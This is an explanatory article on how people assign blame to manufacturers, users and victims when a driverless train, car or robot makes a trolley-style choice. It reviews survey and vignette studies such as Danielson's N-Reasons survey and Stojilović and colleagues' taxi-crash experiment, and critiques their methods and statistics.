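# Who is held responsible when a machine decides: how blame shifts among humans in trolley-style cases

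## What does it mean to hold someone responsible when a machine decides?

A trolley case is a forced choice in which every option leads to serious harm, usually one death against several. Philosophers devised these cases to test moral principles, and psychologists later used them to study how ordinary people make moral judgments. A human makes the choice in the older versions, but more recently researchers have given it to a machine, such as a driverless train, an automated car or a robot, and asked people whom they blame for the result. Many of the answers concern humans who made no choice at the time: the company that built the machine, its owner or passenger, even the person who died. Danielson reported judgments of this kind from an internet survey in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*.

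Researchers often say that responsibility "shifts" in these cases. The word covers at least three effects, which can run in opposite directions, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

### From the tram driver to the machine

The best-known trolley case began as a side example in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people would steer the tram but are appalled at framing the man, although both choices exchange one life for five. Foot argued that the driver faces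 two duties not to injure, and so should do the least injury possible. The judge would have to injure one person to aid others, and the duty to give aid is generally weaker than the duty not to harm.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) moved the choice from the driver to a passer-by. The brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and the passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto a spur, where it will kill one. This is now the standard "switch" case. In the "footbridge" case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about the driver's case said the driver may turn the trolley, and everyone she asked about the footbridge case said the shove is wrong. Thomson herself thought the passer-by may throw the switch too.

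Larger samples show the same order of judgments, but not unanimity. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a public website. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and participants in every country were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the order.

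These figures concern what the person should do, which is a separate question from blame. Thomson thought that someone who throws the switch may wrong the one workman, since he never volunteered his life, even though morality permits throwing it. Likewise, a respondent can approve of a choice and still blame the person who made it. Thomson also noted that the trolley company has made the driver responsible for people's safety, while the passer-by is a private person who happens to be there. Observers may therefore expect more of the driver before either acts.

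When a machine controls the switch, the decider (the agent that makes the choice) is no longer a person, but several people are still involved. The maker designed, programmed, built or sold the machine. The user owns, operates, supervises or rides in it. A bystander, if there is one, is at the scene but did not make the choice. (Thomson used "bystander" for the person who throws the switch, who is the decider here.) The victim may have played some part in the accident, for instance by crossing against a red light. These labels are broad. A car's owner asleep at home and a supervisor with a foot above the brake are both users, but there is no reason to expect people to judge them alike.

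### Causing, deserving blame and having to pay

"The manufacturer was responsible" can mean that something the manufacturer did or failed to do helped cause the death, which is causal responsibility. It can also mean that the manufacturer is connected to the death in a way that makes praise or blame fitting, which is moral responsibility. To blame someone is to respond to them with a negative moral judgement of what they did or failed to do. Someone is legally liable if they can be punished or made to pay under the law.

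Causation, blame and legal liability can easily occur without one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may well not deserve blame. A young child can cause harm without being a morally responsible agent. Legal liability can also differ from blame. A law may require a firm to pay for a defect that no one in the firm could have found, and people may blame someone whom no court would hold liable.

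In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) formally distinguish causing an outcome from being to blame for it. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of causal responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. Yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as the causal responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what the agent knows. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter to a moral verdict. The example is still relevant to manufacturers, because a company that sells thousands of cars with a rule for forced choices does not know which car, if any, will one day apply it.

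Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through the second with a man called John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks an arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems that he must have been aware of four things:

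- what he was doing (starting a treadmill, not switching on a light)
- the moral significance of doing it
- its likely consequences
- the alternatives open to him

Not every philosopher accepts the whole list, and ignorance does not always excuse someone. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill, he may be to blame for not knowing, and therefore for the broken arm.

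A human at the switch usually has both control and knowledge, but when a machine decides, these tend to be split between different people. A passenger may see exactly what is about to happen and have no means of steering. A programmer had control over the rule the car follows, perhaps years earlier, but could not have foreseen the particular street and pedestrians. How much that excuses the programmer depends on how aware of the consequences an agent must be, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that the agent must have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have believed that someone might get hurt. By the second standard, the programmer of a car clearly knew enough. Where no human seems to have had both control and sufficient knowledge, philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap".

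### Three effects with one name

Strictly defined, a responsibility shift is a change in how much responsibility a human receives because a machine, rather than a person, made the decision. *Not in Control, but Liable?*, a set of seven experiments with 2,668 participants, isolates such a change. The researchers described the same injury to a pedestrian and varied who was in the vehicle: the owner of a fully automated private car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi with a driver. None of the three could steer. Participants in both China and South Korea still attributed more responsibility to the occupants of the driverless vehicles than to the ordinary taxi passenger.

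People also say "shift" when blame moves from one human to another while the machine remains the decider, for example from the manufacturer to the owner once the story mentions that the owner chose the settings. They also use it when a person who hands over a decision gets less blame from observers than one who makes it directly.

Suppose a runaway train is heading for five workers, and a railway dispatcher can divert it towards one other worker. The dispatcher may decide alone, pass the decision to a colleague, or pass it to a machine. The machine follows either a rule that a software company installed or one that the dispatcher set. The numbers below are invented and represent each party's average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

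| | Dispatcher decides | Colleague decides | Machine decides, company's rule | Machine decides, dispatcher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher (user) | 60 | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Software company (maker) | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Colleague or machine | – | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Worker who died (victim) | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 120 | 130 | 130 |

When a machine that follows the company's rule replaces the colleague, blame rises from 10 to 40 for the company, from 35 to 40 for the dispatcher and from 15 to 20 for the dead worker. This is the shift in the strict sense. The two machine columns differ only in that 15 points move from the company to the dispatcher. A dispatcher who leaves the decision to the machine under the company's rule gets 40 points of blame, compared with 60 for deciding alone.

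So one researcher could report that automation increases blame on the user, another that it protects the user from blame, and both would be right about this dispatcher because they would be using different baselines. Delegating to a colleague also reduces the dispatcher's blame, from 60 to 35. That is a larger drop than delegating to the machine produces, so the reduction in this example is not specific to machines.

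### How a vignette experiment measures blame

Researchers can't stage fatal accidents, so most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short stories that participants read before answering questions. In a typical example described on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, participants imagined standing on a foggy main road as a car approached a pedestrian. The experimenters varied whether a human or the car itself was driving, whether the car hit the pedestrian or swerved into a wall and killed the driver, and whether the pedestrian was using a crosswalk lawfully or crossing against a red light. This produced eight versions, and each participant read only one.

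Researchers should randomly assign each participant to read one version of the story. With enough participants, those who read about a human driver will then resemble those who read about a self-driving car in age, temper, driving habits and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version they read. Showing each person only one version also keeps participants from guessing the comparison and adjusting their answers to look consistent.

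To show that blame shifts, a study needs a version of the case in which a human decides. If people who read about a self-driving car give its manufacturer 40 points of blame out of 100, that alone isn't evidence of a shift, because they might have given the manufacturer of an ordinary car 40 as well. A good control is hard to write, though. Changing "the driver swerved" to "the car swerved" replaces the decider, but it also turns the human inside from a driver into a passenger, and either change could lower that person's blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* avoids this problem by using an ordinary taxi as the control, so that the human is a passenger whether a person or a machine is driving.

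Experimenters must also choose whether to ask about cause or blame, because "How much did the company cause the death?" and "How much blame does the company deserve?" can get different answers. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham collected both judgements in three studies of accidents involving humans and machines. The form of the answer also matters. In a rating task, participants score each party on its own scale. In an apportionment task, they divide a fixed total, usually 100 points or 100%, among the parties.

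It is natural to assume that the two forms carry the same information and that ratings are just shares nobody has scaled to 100. They are not, because responsibility does not come in a fixed quantity. If two people fire fatal shots at the same man at the same moment, neither is half a killer, and taking one of them out of the story does not make the other worse. Chockler and Halpern's measure of causal responsibility shows the same thing with numbers. They set an agent's degree of responsibility at

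1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. Anyone who is not a cause gets 0. Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. One supporter's vote makes no difference unless five other supporters change sides, so N is 5 and each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. The total is 11/6, or about 1.8. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporting vote is decisive, and each of the six voters has a degree of 1, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) works out within the same framework. Now the total is 6. The sum can also fall below 1. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw would have broken it otherwise, so Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

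Blame depends on knowledge, intention and role as well as causation, and none of the four fixes the total amount of blame. The totals in the dispatcher table range from 85 to 130, which is not an error, because a participant who rates each party separately can blame the company more without blaming anyone else less.

When participants have to divide 100 points of blame, the remaining parties can receive more points when a machine decides, even if nobody's opinion of them has changed. Suppose people judging the colleague's decision give 50 points to the colleague, 30 to the dispatcher, 10 to the company and 10 to the worker. Others read the version with a machine. They think the same of the dispatcher, the company and the worker, but they give the machine nothing because they don't consider it an appropriate target of blame. If they spread its 50 points in the old proportions, the dispatcher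 gets 60, the company 20 and the worker 20, twice what each received before. Dividing points does suit the question of compensation, where the payments together have to match the loss. Rating each party separately gives safer evidence for a claim that people blame makers or victims more when a machine decides.

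## How was the shift of blame onto humans first found?

Researchers first found the shift in survey answers that they had initially taken for protest votes. A team at the University of British Columbia had been running an internet survey on robot ethics since 2009, and one of its nine questions was a trolley case in which a robot controls a train. Some respondents objected that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics. Others picked Neutral to avoid the dilemma or gave extreme reasons for their choice. The team made little of the question for several years. *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) concentrated on military and eldercare robots and left the train to an appendix. Danielson (2015) then reexamined the written reasons and argued that many respondents were blaming the people on the track.

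### How the N-Reasons platform works

The survey ran on a platform called N-Reasons. Respondents read a short scenario, chose Yes, Neutral or No, and had to give a reason. They could write their own or adopt earlier respondents' reasons, which appeared on the page with their vote counts. Someone who adopted several reasons split a single vote among them, so the totals contain fractions. The team divided respondents into groups averaging 53 people, and each group built up its own list of reasons. A typical respondent saw four to six ranked reasons on a page.

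Danielson wanted the platform to approach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgments and principles until they fit together. Here each respondent was supposed to consider everyone else's reasons too. The design also left much less to read. The train question had 826 participants by his count, but only 112 of the reasons received a vote from anyone other than their author. Moon and colleagues found that respondents added fewer new reasons as a group filled, and then mostly voted for existing ones.

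The drawback is that the answers are not independent. If fifty people vote for a reason, one person thought of it and the other forty-nine agreed after seeing it on the page, perhaps with a large vote count beside it. Some of them would have written the same thing unprompted, but there is no way to tell from the votes how many.

### Experiment 1: the Autonomous Train Dilemma

In the Autonomous Train Dilemma, a robot controls a train that is heading for five people, and it can turn the train onto a side track where there is one person. Respondents saw the question "Should the robot turn the train onto the side track?" next to a picture of one of Vancouver's driverless trains. The team surveyed 500 experts and members of the public, recruited over the internet, from March 2009 to August 2011, and 388 students in 13 university classes from November 2011 to January 2015.

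The final count was 307.7 votes for Yes, 309.8 for Neutral and 216.4 for No, so only 37% approved of diverting the train. Moon and colleagues had already found this pattern in the survey's first two runs, with 34% for Yes, 44% for Neutral and 22% for No.

Danielson compared the 37% with a figure of 90% for a human decider, which he took from Mikhail (2007), *Universal moral grammar*. Much of the 53-point gap may come from how the questions were asked. The human figure is the share of people who thought it permissible to divert the trolley. Similarly, in Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, 89% agreed that it was morally permissible for a passenger called Denise to turn an out-of-control train. Someone can think that Denise may turn the train without thinking that she should. The robot survey asked what the robot should do, and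 it let people answer Neutral.

Both features can lower approval even when no machine is involved. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, part of a 2020 survey of philosophers, asked what one ought to do in the standard switch case and let respondents answer that they were undecided or that the question was unclear. Of 1,736 respondents, 63% favoured switching and 13% opposed it. Philosophers are not typical of the public, but 63% is probably a fairer comparison for the train than 90%.

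The figures can also be made comparable by counting only those who took a side. Approval then rises to 59% for the autonomous train and 83% for the philosophers' case, close to Awad and colleagues' 81% for the switch case. That still leaves a large gap of more than 20 points. However, at least 44 of the No votes weren't really against diverting, because they went to reasons that assumed the train could stop. Excluding these as well raises approval for the autonomous train to 64%.

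### Three kinds of reason

The written reasons explain more than the vote totals do. The table lists, in paraphrase, the twelve that Danielson reported. Each percentage is a share of one group, and different groups saw different lists, so a reason with 84% isn't necessarily more popular overall than one with 25%.

| Kind of reason | Answer | What the respondents argued | Votes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
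| Ordinary trolley reasoning | Yes | If deaths are inevitable, the controller should minimise them | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| | Yes | The robot has to pick the best outcome, and stopping is not an option | 12.5 of 19 (66%) |
| | Yes | One is less than five | 7.5 of 15 (50%) |
| | No | A programmed rule would put public safety above individual rights | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| The train should stop | Neutral | Sensors should detect anything on the track and stop the train | 29 of 106 (27%) |
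| | Neutral | Stopping is ideal, but otherwise the side track may do less harm | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| | No | There should be a way to stop, and killing one is no better than killing five | 14 of 43 (33%) |
| Blame for managers or victims | Neutral | Whoever runs the railway let six people get into danger, and the robot should stop the train | 18.4 of 22 (84%) |
| | No | Any competent engineer would let the train stop, and managers who overrode this should go to jail | 30 of 118 (25%) |
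| | Yes | All six were foolish to be there, so save the larger number | 27.8 of 66 (42%) |
| | No | One man should not die because five took the risk of walking on a live track | 20.2 of 44 (46%) |
| | No | The five deserved to die and the one was innocent | 33.8 of 90 (38%) |

The ordinary reasons could apply to any trolley case. They suggest that many respondents understood the question and took it seriously. The student who wrote that stopping was not an option was arguing with classmates, telling them that "it should stop" was an irrelevant answer if they read the question properly.

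Respondents who wanted the train to stop were refusing the dilemma. Danielson calls this wishful thinking, since a heavy train at high speed can't halt quickly. He also reads it as a sign that people expect more of an automated system than of a human. Their votes are almost useless to someone interested in ethics. A person who votes Neutral or No because the train should have sensors hasn't revealed whether one death is better than five. Some of their demands are still sensible as engineering. A railway that runs driverless trains along tracks where people walk ought to have obstacle detection, and a respondent who points this out is criticising the design.

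That criticism easily becomes blame. Two of the reasons in the table combine a demand that the train stop with an accusation against the people who run the railway. Danielson classified both as wishful expectations, but they are also evidence of blame. Together they received about 48 votes, or 6% of the total. The three reasons that involve blaming people on the track received about 82 votes, or 10%.

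Ten percent is a minimum, because he reported only the most popular reasons. Moon and colleagues list another reason from the first runs, the second most popular for No. The person who wrote it called the five "stupid enough" to be standing on the railway and added that a robot must behave predictably so that humans can plan safely. The argument about predictability has merit. If people know that a train always stays on its scheduled track, someone on a side track with no train due has good reason to feel safe, and diverting the train would remove that protection.

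Respondents who blamed the victims split on the vote. Those who thought all six were foolish voted to save the five, while those who thought only the five were at fault voted to protect the one. Danielson points out that the two groups may agree about the ethics and differ only over who was guilty. On this reading, both would spare the innocent first and count lives only if nobody is innocent. Someone could therefore vote No without believing that killing one to save five is wrong.

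These reasons can't show that blame moved. Danielson describes respondents as shifting it from the automated device to the humans in the scene (whom he calls bystanders, although they are the potential victims). But he had asked what the robot should do, not how much blame the robot, its designers, the railway or the people on the track deserved. A respondent who mentions the recklessness of the five is using it to decide who should die, and might well have blamed the designers more if asked.

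Earlier questions may also have led respondents to think about blame. In the first runs, the nine questions came in a fixed order, with the train seventh. The first two were about arming military aircraft, one remote-controlled and the other autonomous. In one group, 29 of 53 votes on the autonomous aircraft supported the view that a human should make the final decision to kill, because a human can bear responsibility for it. In another, 57 of 115 supported the view that machines can't make moral choices or answer for their mistakes. So before they reached the train, which had no responsible human, many respondents had read a demand for one and often endorsed it. Danielson thinks they applied that demand to the people on the track, and worries that a principle meant to restrain autonomous machines could end up harming the machines' victims.

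### Experiment 2: a human at the switch

Without a human version of the case, Danielson could not tell whether the robot had anything to do with the blaming. People might blame the victims of any accident, for instance because they like to think that those who suffer deserve it. Erik Thulin, a student in the research group, had data that could help. In November 2011 he had used the N-Reasons platform to put the standard switch case to 73 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He asked them whether it is permissible for a passer-by to throw the switch.

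Wishful thinking appeared again. Nearly half of the votes, 36 of 73, went to a reason for throwing the switch whose author claimed that the passer-by would also have time to shout a warning to the person on the side track, since one person is easier to get out of the way than five. These respondents approved of diverting the trolley, but apparently in the hope that nobody would die. Nobody blamed the victims, though the platform let respondents do so. Danielson concluded that people deny the dilemma whoever decides, but blame the people on the track only when the decider is a machine.

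The conclusion about blame is much less secure than the one about wishful thinking, because it depends on a difference between two surveys that also differed in many other ways. Thulin's respondents were paid workers, while those in the robot survey were volunteers and students. His other questions were about experimental philosophy, while the robot survey's were about robots. He asked what was permissible, and the winning reason in his survey supported "Strong yes", an answer the robot survey did not offer. Nobody assigned respondents to the surveys at random. Danielson acknowledges most of this and calls the comparison the most tentative part of his results.

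The two cases also give the decider different roles. Thulin's was a passer-by, while the robot was part of a railway, which has engineers, managers and safety rules. A respondent looking for someone to blame will find more candidates there. A closer human equivalent would have been a driver or signal controller who worked for the railway. If respondents had read about such a person, they might have wanted the managers in jail just as much.

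It is also unclear whether 73 people are enough to establish that nobody blames the victims in the human case. If each of them had answered alone, and one in ten of such people would blame the victims, the chance that none of the 73 did so would be 0.9^73, or about 1 in 2,000. That would be strong evidence of a difference. But they were a single group who could read one another's reasons, and half of them settled on the same one. The robot survey had 19 groups, and the published reasons show a popular complaint about the victims in four of them. If the other 15 had none, a group picked at random from that survey would have lacked such a complaint about four times in five (15/19). One group without such a complaint in the human case is therefore weak evidence that the machine made the difference.

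There is also some direct evidence that people criticise victims when a human decides. Hauser and colleagues asked respondents to explain why Denise may turn the train while a man on a footbridge may not shove someone in front of it. They discarded 267 of the 597 explanations because they were blank or added assumptions to the story. One such assumption was that men walking along the tracks are reckless while men working on them are responsible. Another was that the five will hear the train and escape in time. So both of the reactions that surprised Danielson had already occurred with human deciders. Hauser and colleagues don't report how many people made each assumption, and blaming victims may still be more common when a machine decides, but it doesn't happen only then.

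The example also suggests that a small detail of wording could matter a good deal. In the robot survey, all three reasons against the victims describe people walking or strolling on the track, although the groups that gave these reasons could not see each other's lists. Thulin's question mentions only "five people", with no hint of what they were doing there. Readers who picture pedestrians trespassing on a railway will judge them more harshly than readers who picture a maintenance crew, whoever is driving the train.

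### Experiment 3: a death under a driverless car

When Danielson presented these results at a conference, software engineers in the audience suggested that he give respondents a more suitable person to blame, such as an engineer. He added a question to the student survey, asking directly about responsibility when a driverless car accidentally kills a child. Five classes saw the question and cast 92 votes in total.

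The most popular answer, with all 21 votes in its class, was that someone is always responsible in the end. The student who wrote it held responsible first the parent who should have been watching, then the child if the child had gone willingly into the car's path, and the maker if the car was not where it was supposed to be. The student also thought it would be nice if the car could apologise to the family. In another class, 16 of 20 votes went to a more careful version, in which only the parents or guardians were responsible if the car was doing everything it should and a toddler jumped out too close for any car to stop. Under that version, the answer would change if the facts did.

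Other classes disagreed. One popular reason for voting No was that nothing could have been done, whether a human or an AI was driving. A popular reason for voting Neutral was that compensation was the only point of holding anyone responsible, so the matter was a question of insurance. The votes in the five classes, labelled A to E, were as follows.

| Class | Yes, someone is responsible | Neutral | No |
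|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| E | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 38 | 24.5 | 29.5 |

Danielson writes that most participants found some human to blame, but the 38 Yes votes were a majority (56%) only of those who chose Yes or No, and 41% of all 92 votes. The differences between classes are more striking than the total, since one class was unanimous that someone was responsible and another was unanimous that nobody was. Students at the same university are unlikely to have differed so completely before they opened the survey. More likely, an early and persuasive reason swayed each class. Two written reasons account for 37 of the 38 Yes votes, so the result looks more like the opinions of two articulate students than those of 38 people. Danielson also warns against reading too much into these small groups and notes that many students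 skipped the question.

He regards the experiment as confirming that people shift blame onto humans when a machine decides. It shows that some people will hold a human responsible for a death described as an accident. But it was not a trolley case, since the car did not choose between victims. There was also no version with a human driver for comparison, and people ask where the parents were when an ordinary car hits a toddler too. He concedes that asking outright about responsibility also invites respondents to look for a responsible person.

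A poll of readers of a robotics website found similar reactions to a genuine dilemma. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) described an autonomous car that must either hit a child who has tripped in front of a tunnel or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Of the participants, 64% would have the car continue straight. Their most common reason, given by 32%, was that the child was at fault for being there. Among those who preferred to swerve, 14% gave no reason for their choice and said instead that the car should be able to slow down in time. Wishful thinking and blaming the victim therefore also occur outside the N-Reasons platform. But this scenario also had no human driver, and readers imagined themselves as the passenger, which gave them a motive to find fault with the child.

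### What a proper test would need

Scheutz and Malle ran an online experiment that compared judgments of a human and a robot in one version of the trolley case. A similar test for the autonomous train would randomly assign respondents to read about either the robot or a human driver on the same railway. Both versions should explain why people are on the track and why the train can't stop. Respondents would then be less likely to assume that the people were careless or that the brakes worked, though some probably will anyway.

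Respondents would also need to rate the blame of the decider, the designers, the managers and the people on the track, and they should not see one another's answers before giving their own. The loss of information from shared answers can be large. If N people answer in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two members of the same group, the sample is worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

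independent answers. Danielson does not report ρ, but with groups of 53 even a modest value of 0.1 would reduce his 834 votes to the equivalent of about 135. In the driverless car experiment, where whole classes voted alike, the correlation must have been far higher.

The written reasons are still worth collecting, since nobody would have noticed the blaming without them. Respondents could write them in private, and coders who don't know which version each person read could sort them. Suppose that 10% of people mention the victims' fault when a machine decides and 5% do when a human decides. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 independent respondents for each version, compared with the 73 who judged the human case for Thulin.

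## Do controlled experiments confirm that makers and victims are blamed more?

Controlled experiments confirm the shift much more clearly for companies than for victims. People who read about a crash blame a taxi firm or a car manufacturer considerably more if a machine was driving. One large experiment found a small increase in blame for victims, while another, with judges, found that the victim's share of the fault went down. Neither experiment involved a trolley case, where Danielson thought he had seen people blaming victims.

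### The same crash with a human or a machine driving

For *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (2024), Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues asked 2,647 English-speaking participants from several countries to act as investigators of a crash. A taxi without passengers collides with a second car at a busy intersection and injures the second car's driver, the victim. Some participants read that a human was driving the taxi, and others that the taxi was a self-driving car. The researchers deliberately left unclear what had gone wrong. Participants rated how much they blamed the taxi driver or the self-driving car, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

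They then received five pieces of evidence, one at a time. These covered whether the driver or car had

- caused the crash intentionally
- wanted it to happen
- been able to foresee it
- been good at driving
- tried to prevent it

Each of the five answers could be yes or no, and the decider could be a driver or a car, which made 2^6 = 64 versions. About 40 people read each version. After seeing all the evidence, participants rated the driver or car again, then rated each of the other parties on its own scale.

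Unlike the train survey, this experiment randomly assigned people to the human or the machine version and asked them about blame directly.

Before the evidence, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human driver, by 64.0 to 59.8. Afterwards there was no reliable difference, and the average across both groups had risen to 72.9. So the early gap may have been little more than a default suspicion of the machine, which faded as people learned the details. The details also mattered somewhat more for humans. Evidence of intention raised blame by about 12 points for the driver and 6 for the car. The versions with the highest and lowest average blame, 91.5 and 42.8, both had human drivers, while the averages for self-driving cars ranged only from 51.6 to 84.2. (With 40 or so people per version, these extremes are rough.)

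The taxi company, by contrast, received 68.4 points of blame when its car drove itself and 34.8 when its employee drove. The two averages were slightly more than one standard deviation apart (d = 1.05), and few effects in this field are as large. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the self-driving group would blame the company more than a random participant from the other group about 77% of the time.

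It is less clear whether the effect extends to makers. The taxi company can be compared directly because it appears in both versions, but it owns and runs the car, so it is a user. The makers were the programmer, with 70.9 points, and the manufacturer, with 65.7, and only participants who read about the self-driving car rated them. Their nearest counterpart in the human version was the taxi driver's driving instructor, who got 21.1. But an instructor teaches someone who then makes their own decisions, perhaps for decades, whereas the programmer's code is still steering the car when it crashes. An ordinary taxi has a manufacturer too, but Stojilović and colleagues didn't ask how much blame it deserved. Their figures therefore show that people blame makers heavily when a machine drives, but not how much of that blame is due to the machine.

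### Blame for manufacturers

In an earlier and much smaller experiment, *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2016) gave 120 US adults a story about a traffic incident between a pedestrian and a car. They varied whether the car drove itself and whether the pedestrian, the motorist or both were at fault. When the car was at fault, participants assigned less responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver, and more to the manufacturer and the government than when a human drove. The government had no part in the incident, but it presumably decides which cars may use the road.

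Peng Liu's team at Tianjin University found a similar increase for the makers of partly automated cars, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more when the automated system caused a crash than when the driver did. I would expect even a fair observer to blame them somewhat more, because faults in the automation, unlike drivers' mistakes, are usually faults in the product.

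Li and colleagues also ran a trolley case with a human driver as the control. Another 120 US adults read that a human driver or a self-driving car must either let five pedestrians die or hit one to save them. Participants considered hitting the one the moral norm for both. When asked who was obliged to set moral norms for self-driving cars, they named ethics researchers and car manufacturers.

That obligation exists before any accident, so it differs from blame for a death. The two are connected, because someone who thinks a manufacturer ought to choose the car's rule has a reason to blame it for choosing badly or not choosing at all. But participants also assigned the obligation to ethics researchers, whom few people would blame after a crash.

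### Is the extra blame taken from the machine?

The ratings that Stojilović and colleagues collected don't fit the idea, suggested by the word "shift", that humans gain the blame that the machine loses. The table uses the overall average of 72.9 for both deciders because their final ratings did not differ reliably.

| | Human driver | Self-driving car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or car (decider) | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
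| Taxi company | 34.8 | 68.4 | +33.6 |
| Victim | 20.9 | 26.3 | +5.4 |
| Total | 128.6 | 167.6 | +39.0 |

Participants blamed the car as much as they would have blamed a driver, and they gave the company and the victim a combined 39 more points of blame than they would have if a driver had decided.

Some of the added blame may be the same complaint recorded more than once. The car, its programmer, the taxi company and the manufacturer all received between 65 and 73 points. A participant who thought "this thing should never have been on the road" could have given all four a high score for that one reason. Stojilović and colleagues acknowledge that blaming a car may not mean the same as blaming a person, and they did not ask participants what they meant. But this would not explain the victim's extra points, because the victim had nothing to do with building or running the car.

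Other experiments suggest a trade-off. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver, but held the manufacturer and government more responsible when the car drove itself, which looks more like a transfer. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agent was a human or a machine. But both of those agents took part in the accident, and observers may see less need to choose between a car and the company that sent it out.

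### Do people blame victims more?

Blame for the victim rose from 20.9 to 26.3, a statistically solid but small increase (d = 0.22). On the same assumption as before, a random participant from the self-driving group would blame the victim more than one from the human group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An experiment needs about 325 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With 120 people split evenly between two versions, as few as Li and colleagues had in each experiment, the chance is less than one in four. Small studies that find no difference in victim blame are therefore weak evidence that there is none.

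One explanation for the increase is that participants were more confident that the other car had caused the crash when the taxi drove itself. Their average confidence rating was 36.3 in that case and 29.7 when a human drove the taxi, and this gap of 6.6 points is about as large as the gap in blame. The story left the cause open, so a participant who believes that self-driving cars rarely make mistakes has some reason to suspect the other motorist. Such a participant blames the victim because of a guess about what happened, rather than shifting blame from a machine to an innocent human.

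Stojilović and colleagues suggest that people look for sources of blame beyond the vehicle, perhaps partly because they believe autonomous vehicles drive better than humans. They recommend that future experiments measure or control for that belief. A clear account of the crash should remove the effect if people are guessing at the facts, but not if they are looking for a human to blame.

An experiment with judges comes close to testing this. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 531 judges in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio to decide a case in which a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. The taxi didn't brake because glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either the driver's vision or the self-driving car's sensors, depending on the version. The judges also learned that self-driving and ordinary cars had similar accident rates,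 which gave them less reason to assume the machine was the better driver.

The judges divided the fault between the pedestrian and the taxi's side. On average, they gave the pedestrian 57% when a human was driving and 48% when the taxi drove itself. She would receive no compensation if she bore more than half of the fault. In the self-driving version, 67% of the judges gave her a share low enough to receive some compensation, compared with 51% in the human-driver version.

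This seems to contradict the increase in victim blame partly because the judges had to apportion fault instead of rating each party separately. When the ratings in the table are converted into shares, the victim's share of the total is 16.3% (20.9/128.6) with the human driver and 15.7% (26.3/167.6) with the self-driving car. Blame for the company rose so much that the victim's share fell slightly, even though people blamed the victim more. A judge could likewise have thought worse of the pedestrian in the self-driving version and still given her a smaller percentage.

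But the fall of nine percentage points among the judges is much larger than that, and it does not support the idea that people blame the victim more once the facts are clear. The size of the fall also depended on which human driver was used for comparison. In Minnesota and Texas, Rachlinski and Wistrich named the driver Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. The judges assigned the taxi's side 39% of the fault when Brad was driving, 47% when Bonnie was, 43% when DeShawn was, and 52% when the taxi drove itself. The figures for Bonnie and the self-driving taxi were not reliably different, so a study that tested only Bonnie might have suggested that the machine made no difference.

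Victims may even receive more money when a machine injures them. Rachlinski and Wistrich asked another 436 judges to set damages for a pedestrian's pain and suffering in a case where the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both, so the averages differed mostly because of how many judges awarded nothing or a very large sum. Liu's participants also thought that the victim of a crash caused by automation should receive more compensation.

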